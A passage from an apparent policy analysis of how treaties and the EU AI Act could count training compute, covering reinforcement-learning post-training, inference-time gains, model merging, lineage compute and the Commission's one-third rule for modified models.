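Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. Over thousands of problems, behaviors that tend to lead to correct answers, such as checking a step before going on, become more common.

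If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, even though generating the answers used compute. So the model has to be good enough at the start to succeed some of the time.

### Counting the operations

Pre-training compute follows from the number of parameters and tokens. Reinforcement learning has more parts. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, add up three:

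C(total) = C(attempts) + C(updates) + C(scoring)

Under the approximation used for pre-training, a model uses about two operations per parameter to write a token and about six to learn from it. If the developer trains once on every attempt, writing the attempts takes about a quarter of the operations, excluding scoring. The share is higher if the developer discards many attempts. Scoring takes almost no computation when a simple rule checks the answer, but some developers use a second model to judge the working. In Wilhelm and Kao's experiments on a 3-billion-parameter model, the best runs with rule-based scoring used about 72% of their operations to update the model. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the share was 44%. The experiments generated only two attempts per problem, so the proportions may differ in larger projects.

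The attempts take up a larger share of chip time than of operations, because a model writes its answer one token at a time, which leaves much of each chip's capacity idle. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that chips reach 15–35% of peak speed in pre-training. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix.

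*Glasseek* (2026), a report on training a research assistant with 9 billion parameters, shows why chip-hours alone give only a rough estimate of training compute. Fine-tuning on written examples took 240 chip-hours. Reinforcement learning took 1,536 chip-hours for 100 steps, each with 16 problems and eight attempts per problem, or 12,800 attempts in all. If the chips were H100s, the reinforcement learning could have used between 5.5 × 10^19 FLOP, at 1% utilisation, and 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP, at 20%. An inspector with only chip records would face this twentyfold range, but a developer who logged every token could give a much narrower estimate.

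Even a developer with good logs has to decide which compute to count. *KPHarness* (2026), which describes a project on game-playing AI, reports part of its tally as a lower bound because some failed launches left no trace. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a model with published training methods, describes running one stage of fine-tuning at four different learning rates, with each run using 256 chips for 36 hours. The four runs took about 37,000 chip-hours in total, and if only one version was kept, counting just that run would leave out three-quarters of them. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) found that experiments and failed runs took 82% of the 8.34 million chip-hours its models needed, and more than 91% in every stage of post-training. For its latest model, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained separate specialists by reinforcement learning and distilled them into one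 model, so a rule must also say whether the specialists' compute counts toward the final model.

The coding company Cursor combines training with use. It deploys versions of its Composer model, uses customers' interactions as the reward signal, and releases an improved version several times a day. The chips that serve customers therefore also generate training data. A treaty that counts this computation as training would cover part of Cursor's ordinary business, but one that excludes it would let developers move much of their reinforcement learning into products. A model that changes several times a day also has no obvious final training run.

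A definition can answer most of these questions. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), for example, counts both writing attempts and learning from them in its totals, and a treaty could do the same.

### How much developers now spend on post-training

Epoch AI assumed that the extra training for OpenAI's first reasoning models, from 2024, used between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the base model. The extra training for DeepSeek's R1 used about 5.5% as many chip-hours as V3's pre-training. Olmo 3's post-training lasted about nine days, but pre-training still accounted for most of its chip-hours.

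In contrast, two 2026 models from Cursor appear to have received most of their compute after the base model was pre-trained. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold and spent more compute on post-training than the base model's developer had spent on pre-training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes 85% of the newer model's compute to additional training and reinforcement learning, and the other 15% to the base model, Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2.5. Cursor therefore added between five and six times the base model's compute, far above the 15% at which Pistillo and Villalobos would start counting fine-tuning. Nobody outside the company has audited these figures, and the 85% includes further training on code as well as reinforcement learning.

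OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published such a breakdown for any of their closed 2026 models, and no outside estimate seems to exist. Cursor's proportions may be unusual, because it started with a model somebody else had paid for and specialised it for one kind of work. But they undermine one of Heim and Koessler's reasons for counting only pre-training, that later training adds little to the total. If a base model took 2 × 10^24 FLOP and its new owner trained it further in Composer 2.5's proportions, the total would be 1.3 × 10^25. Counting only pre-training would leave out more than five-sixths of it.

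### Expressing a gain as training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit for comparing these improvements, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same rise in performance without the improvement. If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP scores as well with a new technique as an otherwise similar model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP scores without it, the gain is 5.

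Pistillo and Villalobos report that, on a mathematics benchmark, letting a model make ten times as many attempts at each problem helped as much as training it with five times the compute.

Heim and Koessler put such gains from improvements after pre-training at fivefold to twentyfold, and Epoch AI's later estimate for reasoning training, about tenfold, falls in the middle of that range. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate a gain of about a hundredfold from heavy computation at the time of use. But a gain measured on mathematics is weak evidence of a model's ability to write a persuasive letter or plan an experiment. A regulator also can't simply multiply the gains from two techniques, because they may overlap. Reasoning training works partly by teaching a model to write longer answers, so some of its benefit comes from extra computation at the time of use.

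### Improvements that leave the parameters alone

Several techniques make a model more capable without any training. The simplest is to let it reason for longer before it answers, so it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again.

Another is repeated sampling, in which a program picks one of the model's many answers to the same question, either by majority vote, as in DeepSeek's tests of R1's students, or by testing each. If a model solves a programming problem 5% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

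1 − (1 − 0.05)^n

which is 92% for 50 attempts. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and somebody must be able to recognise the right answer. This is why the largest gains are in mathematics and programming. On one coding benchmark that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, using a thousand times more compute per problem was worth more than a hundredfold increase in training compute.

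Developers can also connect a model to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, so that it can look up facts or test its work. Scaffolding is the software around the model that divides a long job into steps, calls the tools and feeds the results back. *KPHarness* describes refining a scaffold without changing the model's parameters. The refinement took 2,481 practice episodes and more than 233,000 steps in the game environment, and the paper calls it "parameter-update-free but not computation-free". A rule that counts only operations that change parameters would not count any of this computation.

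### The proposal to convert use into training

Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to treat unusually heavy computation during a model's use as extra training. They first estimate a normal level of compute per request, which grows roughly with the square root of training compute and is about 10^11 operations for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. They then convert any compute above that level into an equivalent amount of training compute. Raising compute during use by a factor of 100 to 1,000 can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. Most abilities level off after that, but in mathematics and coding, raising it by a factor of 10^5 to 10^6 can replace a 10^3- to 10^4-fold increase in training compute.

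Their worked example contains a slip. A developer raises the compute used to run a model from 10^11 to 10^15 operations, which they count as three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) when it is four. The example works if the higher figure is 10^14, which they use correctly earlier in the paper. Three orders of magnitude in running the model then count as two in training, so the model's 10^24 FLOP of training compute is equivalent to 10^26, above the European threshold. With 10^15 the conclusion probably still holds, since most abilities would already have levelled off, but their conversion rates don't cover a rise of exactly four orders of magnitude.

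A more serious problem is that the baseline of 10^11 operations is roughly what a model trained with 10^24 FLOP needs to write one token, although Pistillo and Villalobos define compute at use per request. If such a model is trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D gives it about 9 × 10^10 parameters, and it needs about 1.8 × 10^11 operations per token. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens then takes about 1.8 × 10^14 operations, which is three orders of magnitude above normal if their rule is read literally. On that reading, nearly any model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP would cross the European threshold by answering a question at moderate length. A workable version would have to define the normal compute for a whole answer.

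They caution that developers may not find heavy use a worthwhile way around the law, because it is expensive for every question. They also caution that the savings in mathematics and coding are so large that regulators might have to watch hundreds of models above 10^23 FLOP and even more above 10^22.

Another difficulty for a treaty is that the conversion depends on what a user does. The same model could be below the limit when it answers once and above it when someone runs it a thousand times. A developer that has published the parameters can't control how heavily people use the model. And if a treaty forbids *training* above a limit, nobody would find out that a model had crossed it until after the model existed. It would be simpler to assume heavy use in advance and set a lower limit for everyone. Allowing for a hundredfold gain would turn a limit of 10^26 into 10^24, but the lower limit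 would also cover many models that nobody uses intensively.

### The case that training thresholds are obsolete

GPT-5 is the best example for sceptics of pre-training limits. If SemiAnalysis is right, OpenAI improved its flagship models for 18 months through post-training alone, using the same base model. In that case, a limit on pre-training compute could have applied to GPT-4o, but not to anything OpenAI did to it afterwards.

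The argument also applies to companies that don't pre-train their own models, as with Cursor's later models. By Cursor's figures, Composer 2.5 came within a percentage point of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 on two public coding benchmarks, though GPT-5.5 was 13 points ahead on one of them. A company that starts from a published model can apparently get close to some leading models in a valuable field without a large pre-training run. Users can then add capability that won't appear in any training record by paying for more computation.

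Lowering the threshold helps only for a time. Barnett, who supports a treaty, accepts that a dramatically more efficient way of building AI could make training thresholds useless, and he considers such a discovery almost impossible to reverse. He also notes that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Monitoring everywhere a model could be run is a much larger job than monitoring everywhere one could be trained.

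### Why large base models still matter

Post-training depends on what the model can already do. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compares ways of dividing a fixed amount of compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning. At low budgets it was best to spend nearly everything on pre-training, because extra reinforcement learning couldn't make up for a weaker pre-trained model. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Models that small are very different from GPT-5, and the rising share gives the sceptics some support. But work on larger models also suggests that post-training depends on the starting model. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on small models achieved little, and Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that better pre-training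 led to better results from later reinforcement learning.

GPT-4.5 doesn't show that pre-training had stopped working, either. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, from tmychow's personal newsletter, uses Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate how much benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5, with about ten times GPT-4's compute, did at least as well as that trend predicts. Post-training was a cheaper way to improve models at the time.

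Post-training won't keep using relatively little compute if developers continue to expand it. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. Starting at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training after eight months, and each further increase would then need a much larger total budget. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. AFP reported that OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there seems to be no public estimate of its training compute to compare with the forecast. Cursor's plans are consistent with the forecast, since the company says it is now training a significantly larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

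A treaty can also count large-scale post-training. It uses the same chips as pre-training, developers can log the tokens, and Wilhelm and Kao's three-part sum shows what to add. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty goes further by giving post-training its own limit. The sceptics' argument is therefore a strong objection to a rule that counts only pre-training, but a much weaker one to a rule that counts every stage and lowers its limit as methods improve.

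This reply is weakest on computation at use. Barnett suggests that if dangerous results require a great deal of it, people may be able to produce them only on large clusters that inspectors already watch. That protection weakens with time. Epoch AI argues that harder tasks need more computation at use, but that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls fast. A task that needs a monitored cluster in one year may need only a few unmonitored chips some years later.

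## Merged models and training divided into several runs

Merging combines the parameters of finished models. It needs almost no hardware, whereas post-training on the scale that Cursor describes needs a lot. The merged model can sometimes do things that none of the originals could do alone. All of its training happened in earlier runs, possibly by different developers, so a limit that applies to each run separately doesn't cover the merged model unless one of those runs exceeded it.

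### Averaging related models

The simplest merge is a weighted average. If θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the parameters of two models with the same design, then

θ(merged) = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ at one half, a parameter that is 0.2 in one model and 0.4 in the other becomes 0.3. For two models with 7 billion parameters each, this takes about 2 × 10^10 multiplications and additions, roughly what either model needs to write a word or two.

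A more flexible version starts from the base model that both parents came from. Subtracting the base's parameters from those of a fine-tuned model gives a list of the changes that fine-tuning made, which researchers call a task vector (τ). The developer adds several of these lists to the base, each with its own weight:

θ(merged) = θ(base) + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

The lists of parameter changes often conflict. If training in mathematics raised a parameter by 0.3 and training in Japanese lowered it by 0.3, adding the two changes cancels both. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) describes two methods that reduce these conflicts. TIES-Merging discards the smallest changes, chooses whether each parameter should rise or fall, and averages only the changes in that direction. DARE discards a random share of each model's changes and scales up the rest.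 If it discards 90% of them, it multiplies the remaining 10% by ten.

### Sakana AI's evolutionary search

Akiba and his co-authors at Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, wanted a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese. They had three parent models with 7 billion parameters each, all built from Mistral-7B. Shisa Gamma was good at Japanese, and WizardMath and Abel were good at mathematics in English. People who merged models at the time chose the merging weights largely by intuition, so the team used an evolutionary algorithm to choose them.

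Each recipe in the main experiment had only six numbers, two for each parent. One number controlled how many of the parent's changes to keep, and the other controlled how heavily to weight them. The program built a merged model from each recipe, tested it on 1,069 school mathematics problems in Japanese, and used the scores to choose the next recipes. After 1,000 trials, the team kept the best recipe.

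In a second experiment, the program left the parameters unchanged and searched for a new path through the layers, the stages that text passes through inside a model. The merged model might run through most of one parent's layers and then alternate between the two parents. There were 64 layers, each usable up to three times, so the program had 192 places to switch on or off. It also adjusted the strength of the signal between layers, and performance fell by more than 20 percent without that adjustment.

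The table gives percentages for mathematics and an average over nine tasks for general Japanese.

| Model | Parameters | Mathematics in Japanese | General Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma | 7 billion | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath | 7 billion | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel | 7 billion | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| Parameter merge of all three | 7 billion | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Layer merge of Abel and Shisa Gamma | 10 billion | 36.4 | 53.2 |
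| Both methods combined | 10 billion | 55.2 | 66.2 |
| DARE with TIES, no search | 7 billion | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| TIES, no search | 7 billion | 4.4 | 63.7 |
| Stacked layers, no search | 9 billion | 0.0 | 16.1 |
| WizardMath after fine-tuning | 7 billion | 43.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | not published | 50.4 | – |

The test had only 250 problems, too few for the lead over GPT-3.5 to be meaningful, but the gain of 22 points over the best parent is far too large to be chance. It is less clear how much of that gain is new mathematical ability. An answer counted only if the model wrote its reasoning in Japanese, and WizardMath, which scored 18.4% here, scores 83.2% on the English version of the test. Part of the gain therefore came from making existing ability usable in Japanese. The merge did more than that, however, because the merged model also solved a problem that WizardMath failed even in English.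 The problem required knowing that the festival of Setsubun falls on the day before spring begins.

The settings of the search allow a rough estimate of its compute. If each problem and answer took 400 tokens, 1,000 models answering 1,069 problems processed about 4.3 × 10^8 tokens. At two operations per parameter for each token,

C ≈ 2 × (7 × 10^9) × (4.3 × 10^8) ≈ 6 × 10^18 FLOP.

The layer search tested 12,800 candidates on 200 problems each, which took about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. The Japanese parent's earlier training on 100 billion tokens of Japanese text took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. *MERGE³* (2025) estimates that a single Nvidia 4090, a consumer graphics card, could test 1,000 merged models on 1,000 problems in about 62 days, and reduces the time by using fewer problems. Bayesian optimisation, another search method, produces competitive merged models after far fewer trials, according to *Model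 Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026).

By the same arithmetic, the search still used about a hundred times as much compute as one fine-tuning run on the same 1,069 problems. Merging produced a better model than fine-tuning did, but the compute saving came from the parent models' earlier training, which Sakana AI did not have to do. A treaty would have to specify whether such a search counts as training, since it sets the new model's parameters only by testing candidates, though at this scale the answer hardly affects the total compute.

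### Cohere's merged specialists

Companies also merge models they have trained themselves. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes how the Canadian developer made a released model with 111 billion parameters. After pre-training, Cohere fine-tuned the model to follow instructions and made six copies, which separate teams trained as specialists in code, mathematics, safety, languages, long documents and answering from retrieved documents. Cohere merged the six into one model, trained six new specialists from the merged model, mostly by reinforcement learning, and merged those as well. A last round of training improved the writing style and repaired faults left by the merging.

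Cohere used plain weighted averages and chose the weights by hand through trial and error. More complex methods brought no significant improvement. Averaging took little computation, but testing took a lot because the company tracked 500 separate measures of quality.

The merged model kept most of what the specialists could do. The code specialist scored 87.0% on one set of Python problems and the released model 86.2%. The score fell more, from 64.6% to 55.7%, on translating COBOL, an old business language, into Python. On a test of editing code, the released model scored 14.7% and the specialist 8.9%. The last round of training also affected these scores, so they don't isolate the effect of merging.

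Cohere trained the twelve specialist models separately so that teams could work at the same time, use different methods for different subjects, and rebalance the final model without retraining it. Nothing in this approach suggests evasion. A treaty that defined a training run narrowly would still treat the models as twelve small projects.

### When merging fails

Most careless merges perform badly. Stacking layers from Abel and Shisa Gamma by a standard recipe produced a model that solved none of the 250 problems. Merging with TIES at standard settings produced a model that did worse than every parent model.

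Averaging also requires a common ancestor. Two networks that start from different random numbers can learn the same skill with their internal units in a different order, so averaging the thousandth parameter of one with the thousandth parameter of the other mixes unrelated numbers. Stacking layers doesn't strictly need a shared base, but it has a similar weakness. Akiba and colleagues found that their signal adjustment stopped working when one parent had been fine-tuned for much longer than the other.

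Closely related models can still interfere with each other when merged. Cohere left out one specialist at a time to find which ones harmed the others, and traced some of the harm to small differences in style or formatting. It gave each specialist some data from the other subjects, and concluded that consistency between specialists mattered more than the best possible score from each. Adding irrelevant models does less damage. When Sakana AI added eight models for other languages and for biomedicine to the search, the mathematics score fell from 50.0% to 40.8%.

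Merging works best on models that share most of their training, so a developer can't average just any two strong models from the internet and expect a stronger one. Because the parent models often share a base model, a rule that adds up their training compute will often count that base model more than once.

### Enlarging a trained model

The layer merges above had 10 billion parameters, more than any of the models they combined. Developers can also enlarge a model and then continue training it. They copy the trained parameters of a small model into part of a larger one and fill the rest with new parameters or copies of the old ones. The larger model learns faster than one that starts from random parameters.

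The savings of 20–76% that Pistillo and Villalobos collected come from experiments published between 2022 and 2024. The highest, 76.4%, was for DeiT-B, an image classifier. The same method saved 39.2% on BERT-Base, an early language model, and 59.9% on a small GPT. Another method, which started from models half the size, saved 44.7% and 22.5% on two language models. All of these models are tiny by current standards, and it isn't certain that the savings hold for models thousands of times larger.

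A saving of s means the developer needs (1 − s) times the usual compute. With a 50% saving, a model that would take 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train from scratch takes 7.5 × 10^23, which is below a limit of 10^24 even if the rule counts every stage. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore halve the threshold for enlarged models, or cut it to a fifth to allow for the largest savings. Half looks about right given the evidence from language models, but a fifth would rest on one result with images.

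### Three kinds of splitting

People use "splitting" for three different practices. In one, a developer trains a model, stops, and trains it again later, as with Model A or a company that continues training someone else's published model. In another, a developer trains several copies of a model in parallel and merges them, as Cohere did. Both of these raise a problem of definition for a treaty, because inspectors might know about every run and still disagree about whether to add them together. Negotiators faced the same question over groups of nuclear explosions.

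The remaining practice is to spread one training run over several sites. This is clearly one run, so all its operations count, but inspectors have to find it. That is one reason to limit the size of unmonitored clusters. Barnett concludes that states would need further monitoring or restrictions if such methods advanced far enough to train dangerous models on clusters that the rules permit individually.

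### Lineage compute

For the two problems of definition, a treaty could count a model's lineage compute: the training compute of the model and of every model whose parameters it inherits, with each training step counted once. In symbols,

L(M) = Σ C(s), summed over every distinct training step s behind model M.

The word "distinct" matters. Suppose the limit is 10^24 FLOP. A developer trains a base model with 8 × 10^23, makes three copies, trains each copy with another 1.5 × 10^23, and merges them. The merge itself costs practically nothing. Four ways of counting give four totals:

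| What the rule counts | Total (FLOP) | Over 10^24? |
|---|---|---|
| The largest single run | 8 × 10^23 | No |
| The base and one branch | 9.5 × 10^23 | No |
| Lineage compute | 1.25 × 10^24 | Yes |
| The sum of the three parents' totals | 2.85 × 10^24 | Yes |

The last method is wrong because it counts the base model three times. The error grows when developers merge repeatedly. Cohere merged six specialist models, trained six more from the result and merged those, so adding up the parents at each merge would count the original pre-training 36 times. A developer who averages ten saved copies from a single run, a common way to smooth out noise, would seem to have used almost ten times the actual compute if the copies were saved near the end of the run.

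Sakana AI's merge shows how adding up the parents' training compute could restrict developers the limit isn't meant for. If Mistral had trained its base model on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did with Llama 3, the base would have taken about 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Assuming the mathematics training was modest, the merged model's lineage compute would be only slightly higher and below the limit. Adding the three parents' totals would count the shared base three times and give about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over the limit.

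Lineage compute treats successive runs and the enlarging of a model the same way, because in both cases the later model starts from the earlier one's parameters. It doesn't cover distillation, which transfers no parameters, so a treaty would still need a separate rule for teacher models.

### Overcounting and accidental breaches

More lineage compute doesn't reliably mean more capability. The stacked model that solved no problems and the evolved layer merge that solved 36.4% had the same two parents, so their lineage compute differs only by the compute used in the search. Some developers merge copies trained in the same way with different random numbers. Each copy adds its full compute to the total, but merging them mainly improves reliability. In the example above, the merged model is probably about as capable as a model trained with between 9.5 × 10^23 and 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP. A good merge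 of specialists may be near the top of that range, and a poor one may fall below it.

Merges by hobbyists are harder to control. Suppose the developer publishes two of the three branches and never merges them. Each is lawful, at 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Anyone who downloads both and averages them on a home computer has made a model with a lineage compute of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over the limit. That person has broken the treaty without training anything, and may not know it. Inspectors who monitor large clusters could not detect the merge. Effective control has to apply to the publisher, who could leave room under the limit for foreseeable merges but can't foresee all of them.

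An exemption for small additions would spare many of these people. Pistillo and Villalobos derive their 15% cut-off for fine-tuning from a scaling law, under which a 2% fall in prediction error, about the smallest that is statistically clear, needs 14.4% more compute:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

The law describes general training, so we can learn little from it about a short course of training in one dangerous subject. How the treaty applies the exemption to branches also matters. Each branch in the example is almost 19% of the base, so it counts. Four branches of 14% would each be exempt, though they total 56%. Pistillo and Villalobos apply their 15% threshold to fine-tuning "in one instance or in the aggregate", and for merged models the aggregate would have to include every branch.

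A further objection is that counting lineage compute could discourage safety training. Cohere trained one of its specialists to make the merged model refuse harmful requests, and lineage compute would include that training. A developer close to the limit could skip such training to leave more compute for other work. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for counting development compute. Among the aims are to avoid discouraging responsible work of this kind and to leave less room for gaming. These aims conflict here because exempting safety training would give developers a reason to label other training as safety training. Safety training usually needs little compute, so a small fixed allowance is probably safer than an unlimited exemption.

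### Who would keep the records

A company that trains and merges everything itself can add up the compute from its own logs. The EU's guidelines address this case. People who merge other developers' models usually have no such logs. Akiba and colleagues note that publishers often release a model without its data or a detailed account of its training, and that the training data for WizardMath and Abel isn't public. Without the number of tokens, outsiders can't calculate the compute properly. The number of models adds to the difficulty. Pistillo and Villalobos report that by the end of 2024, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Llama alone.

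Cloud companies could supply part of the record. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that they estimate how much compute each customer uses. A customer's total is an upper bound on the compute used for any one of their jobs, so it can rule out large training runs even if the company doesn't know what the customer was doing. If one customer trained the base and all three branches in the example, the company would see at least 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP and could ask questions, but if four customers split the work, every account would be under the limit. The company also can't see a merge that someone does at home.

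Publishers could pass the information on with each model, as they do with licences. WizardMath's licence allowed only non-commercial research, so Sakana AI released its merged model on the same terms. It then made a second version from parents with open licences, which scored 52.4% in mathematics. Sakana AI could trace the terms because each parent came with its licence. A treaty could require publishers to state a model's parents and lineage compute, with an identifier for each training step so that the next developer can avoid counting it twice. This would work for new models whose publishers cooperate, but regulators would have to estimate lineage compute for the tens of thousands of models already online.

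### Reading descent from the parameters

When records are missing or false, inspectors can compare two models' parameters for evidence that one was derived from the other. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so its parameters stay close to those of the original, whereas unrelated models don't match in this way. Two lists of n independent random numbers have a chance correlation of about 1/√n, which is roughly 0.00001 for 7 billion parameters. Real networks share some structure even when trained independently, so the practical margin is smaller, but a strong match across many layers would be hard to explain as coincidence.

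Merges can be even easier to recognise. A layer merge contains its parents' layers unchanged. In a plain weighted average, every parameter of the merged model combines the parents' corresponding parameters in the same proportions. An inspector who has the parents can therefore solve for those few proportions, using billions of parameters that each supply an equation. Further training after the merge, such as Cohere's final round, makes the fit less exact but does not necessarily eliminate it.

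The comparison has limits that matter for a treaty. It probably gets weaker as a developer adds more compute in later training, which is when lineage matters most. A developer can also reorder a network's internal units without changing what the model does, so the inspector has to line up the two models' units before comparing them. A match shows that two models are related, but it may not show which came first, and it doesn't show how many training operations separate them. The inspector also needs the parameters of both models. Those are available for models on Hugging Face, but a company with a closed model would have to let inspectors run the comparison on its premises.

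## The European Union's one-third rule for modified models

The EU's AI Act counts the compute from every stage of a model's training, so a developer can't stay below its threshold by splitting the work into several runs. The act is less clear about models that pass from one company to another. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) is the main text on those. Under these guidelines, a company that changes someone else's model normally takes on a developer's legal duties if the change uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

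The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means. But the Commission enforces this part of the act and will base its decisions on the guidelines.

### The cumulative count

The act has two levels of duties for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider whose model poses systemic risk must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

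Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. According to Recital 111, in the act's explanatory preamble, this total includes compute used for all activities intended to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

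The guidelines add a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The Commission generally regards a model trained with more compute than this as general-purpose if it can produce language or turn text into images or video. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with that much compute and another 126 that might have been.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has crossed 10^25 FLOP or will do so. Developers plan their compute in advance, so the duty to notify can arise before training starts. The provider may use benchmark results or forecasts to argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but it can't avoid the classification by arguing that its safety measures have dealt with the risk.

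### One model from pre-training onwards

After pre-training, developers fine-tune, distil and merge their models, or quantise them, which means storing each parameter with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. The Commission concedes that this makes it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. It therefore treats a model's lifecycle as beginning at the start of the large pre-training run. Anything the provider then does with the model, or others do on its behalf, counts as part of the same model, whether it happens before or after release.

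Under this rule, Cohere's twelve specialists and the model it merged from them count as one model. The versions of a product that Cursor updates several times a day also count as one model, at least as far as Cursor's own work is concerned. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the pre-trained GPT-4o, EU law would treat all four as one model with a growing compute total. The provider has to keep the documentation up to date and assess the risks continuously, but it doesn't have to start again with each release.

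The rule prevents a company from resetting its count by giving the next version a new name. It leaves open whether the count should combine the compute used for separate versions of the same base model. Suppose a company pre-trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and makes five versions from it, each using another 5 × 10^23. Each version's total is 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, but the family's total is 1.05 × 10^25. If all five are legally one model, the larger figure might apply.

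It is also uncertain how the rule treats a student model that a company distils from its own teacher model. The Commission mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make it unclear where one model ends and another begins, so a student could count as a version of its teacher and share its status. The "Incognito" model described earlier, whose developer sells only the student, would then have the same status as its teacher. But a student that had its own large pre-training run would seem to count as a separate model.

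### What goes into the total

An annex to the guidelines lists what a provider should add up when it checks whether a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

| Computation | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Any training that changes the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples thrown away | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Earlier training of models whose parameters the developer merges or reuses | Yes |
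| Training the teacher of a distilled model | No |
| Training helper models, such as those that score answers | No |
| Tests that don't improve the model | No |
| Research and failed experiments that only teach the staff something | No |

Only some discarded work counts toward the compute total. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed them to find the ten. But if an experiment in generating data fails and the developer throws away the results, that compute doesn't count. Olmo 3's developers ran one stage of fine-tuning at four learning rates, which could be argued to resemble either case. The developers learned from the three unused runs which setting worked best, which suggests leaving those runs out. But picking the best of four models is much like picking the best ten of 100 samples.

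The annex doesn't specifically mention the attempts a model writes during reinforcement learning. They fit the description of private synthetic data, so they probably count. Training a separate model to score the attempts doesn't count, but running it might, since the general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

The exception for public data exists because a developer often can't distinguish a chatbot's text from other text on the web. Read literally, though, it also lets a developer generate a dataset, publish it and leave the compute used to generate it out of the total. The omitted compute would be small for a dataset like the one DeepSeek used to train R1's students, but it could be large if developers generate most of their training data this way.

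Leaving out the teacher's compute matters more. The student model that DeepSeek built on Llama 70B counts as about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly all of it from Meta's pre-training. Adding the compute used to train R1, the teacher, would bring the total to roughly 9.8 × 10^24, just under the threshold. If R1 had taken slightly more compute, including it would have put the student over the threshold.

The developer of a merged model must include the compute behind all the parameters it combines, but the annex doesn't specify what to do when the parent models share a base model. Counting the base model's compute once per parent would inflate the total above the merged model's lineage compute, which counts it only once.

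A provider may estimate these figures by any method it believes is accurate to within 30%. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, a draft from April 2025, had allowed approximations only if they changed the result by less than 5%. The looser margin is realistic, given how widely chip utilisation varies in reinforcement learning, but it makes a one-third threshold hard to apply reliably. If the estimates for the original and the modification can each be off by 30%, an estimated ratio of one third could correspond to an actual ratio anywhere from 18% to 62%.

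### When a modifier becomes a provider

A downstream modifier is a company or person, other than the original provider, who changes a general-purpose model. The act doesn't specify when a modifier becomes the provider of the result. The Commission starts from a general idea in EU product law that a substantially changed product may count as new. For AI models, it looks for a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

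Modifiers need something easier to check, so the Commission offers compute as an indication. A modifier probably becomes a provider if

C(modification) > ⅓ × C(original).

The Commission sets a relative limit because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. The formula C ≈ 6 × N × D shows why. If the modifier trains all N parameters on D(new) tokens, and the original developer trained them on D(old), then

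C(modification) / C(original) = (6 × N × D(new)) / (6 × N × D(old)) = D(new) / D(old).

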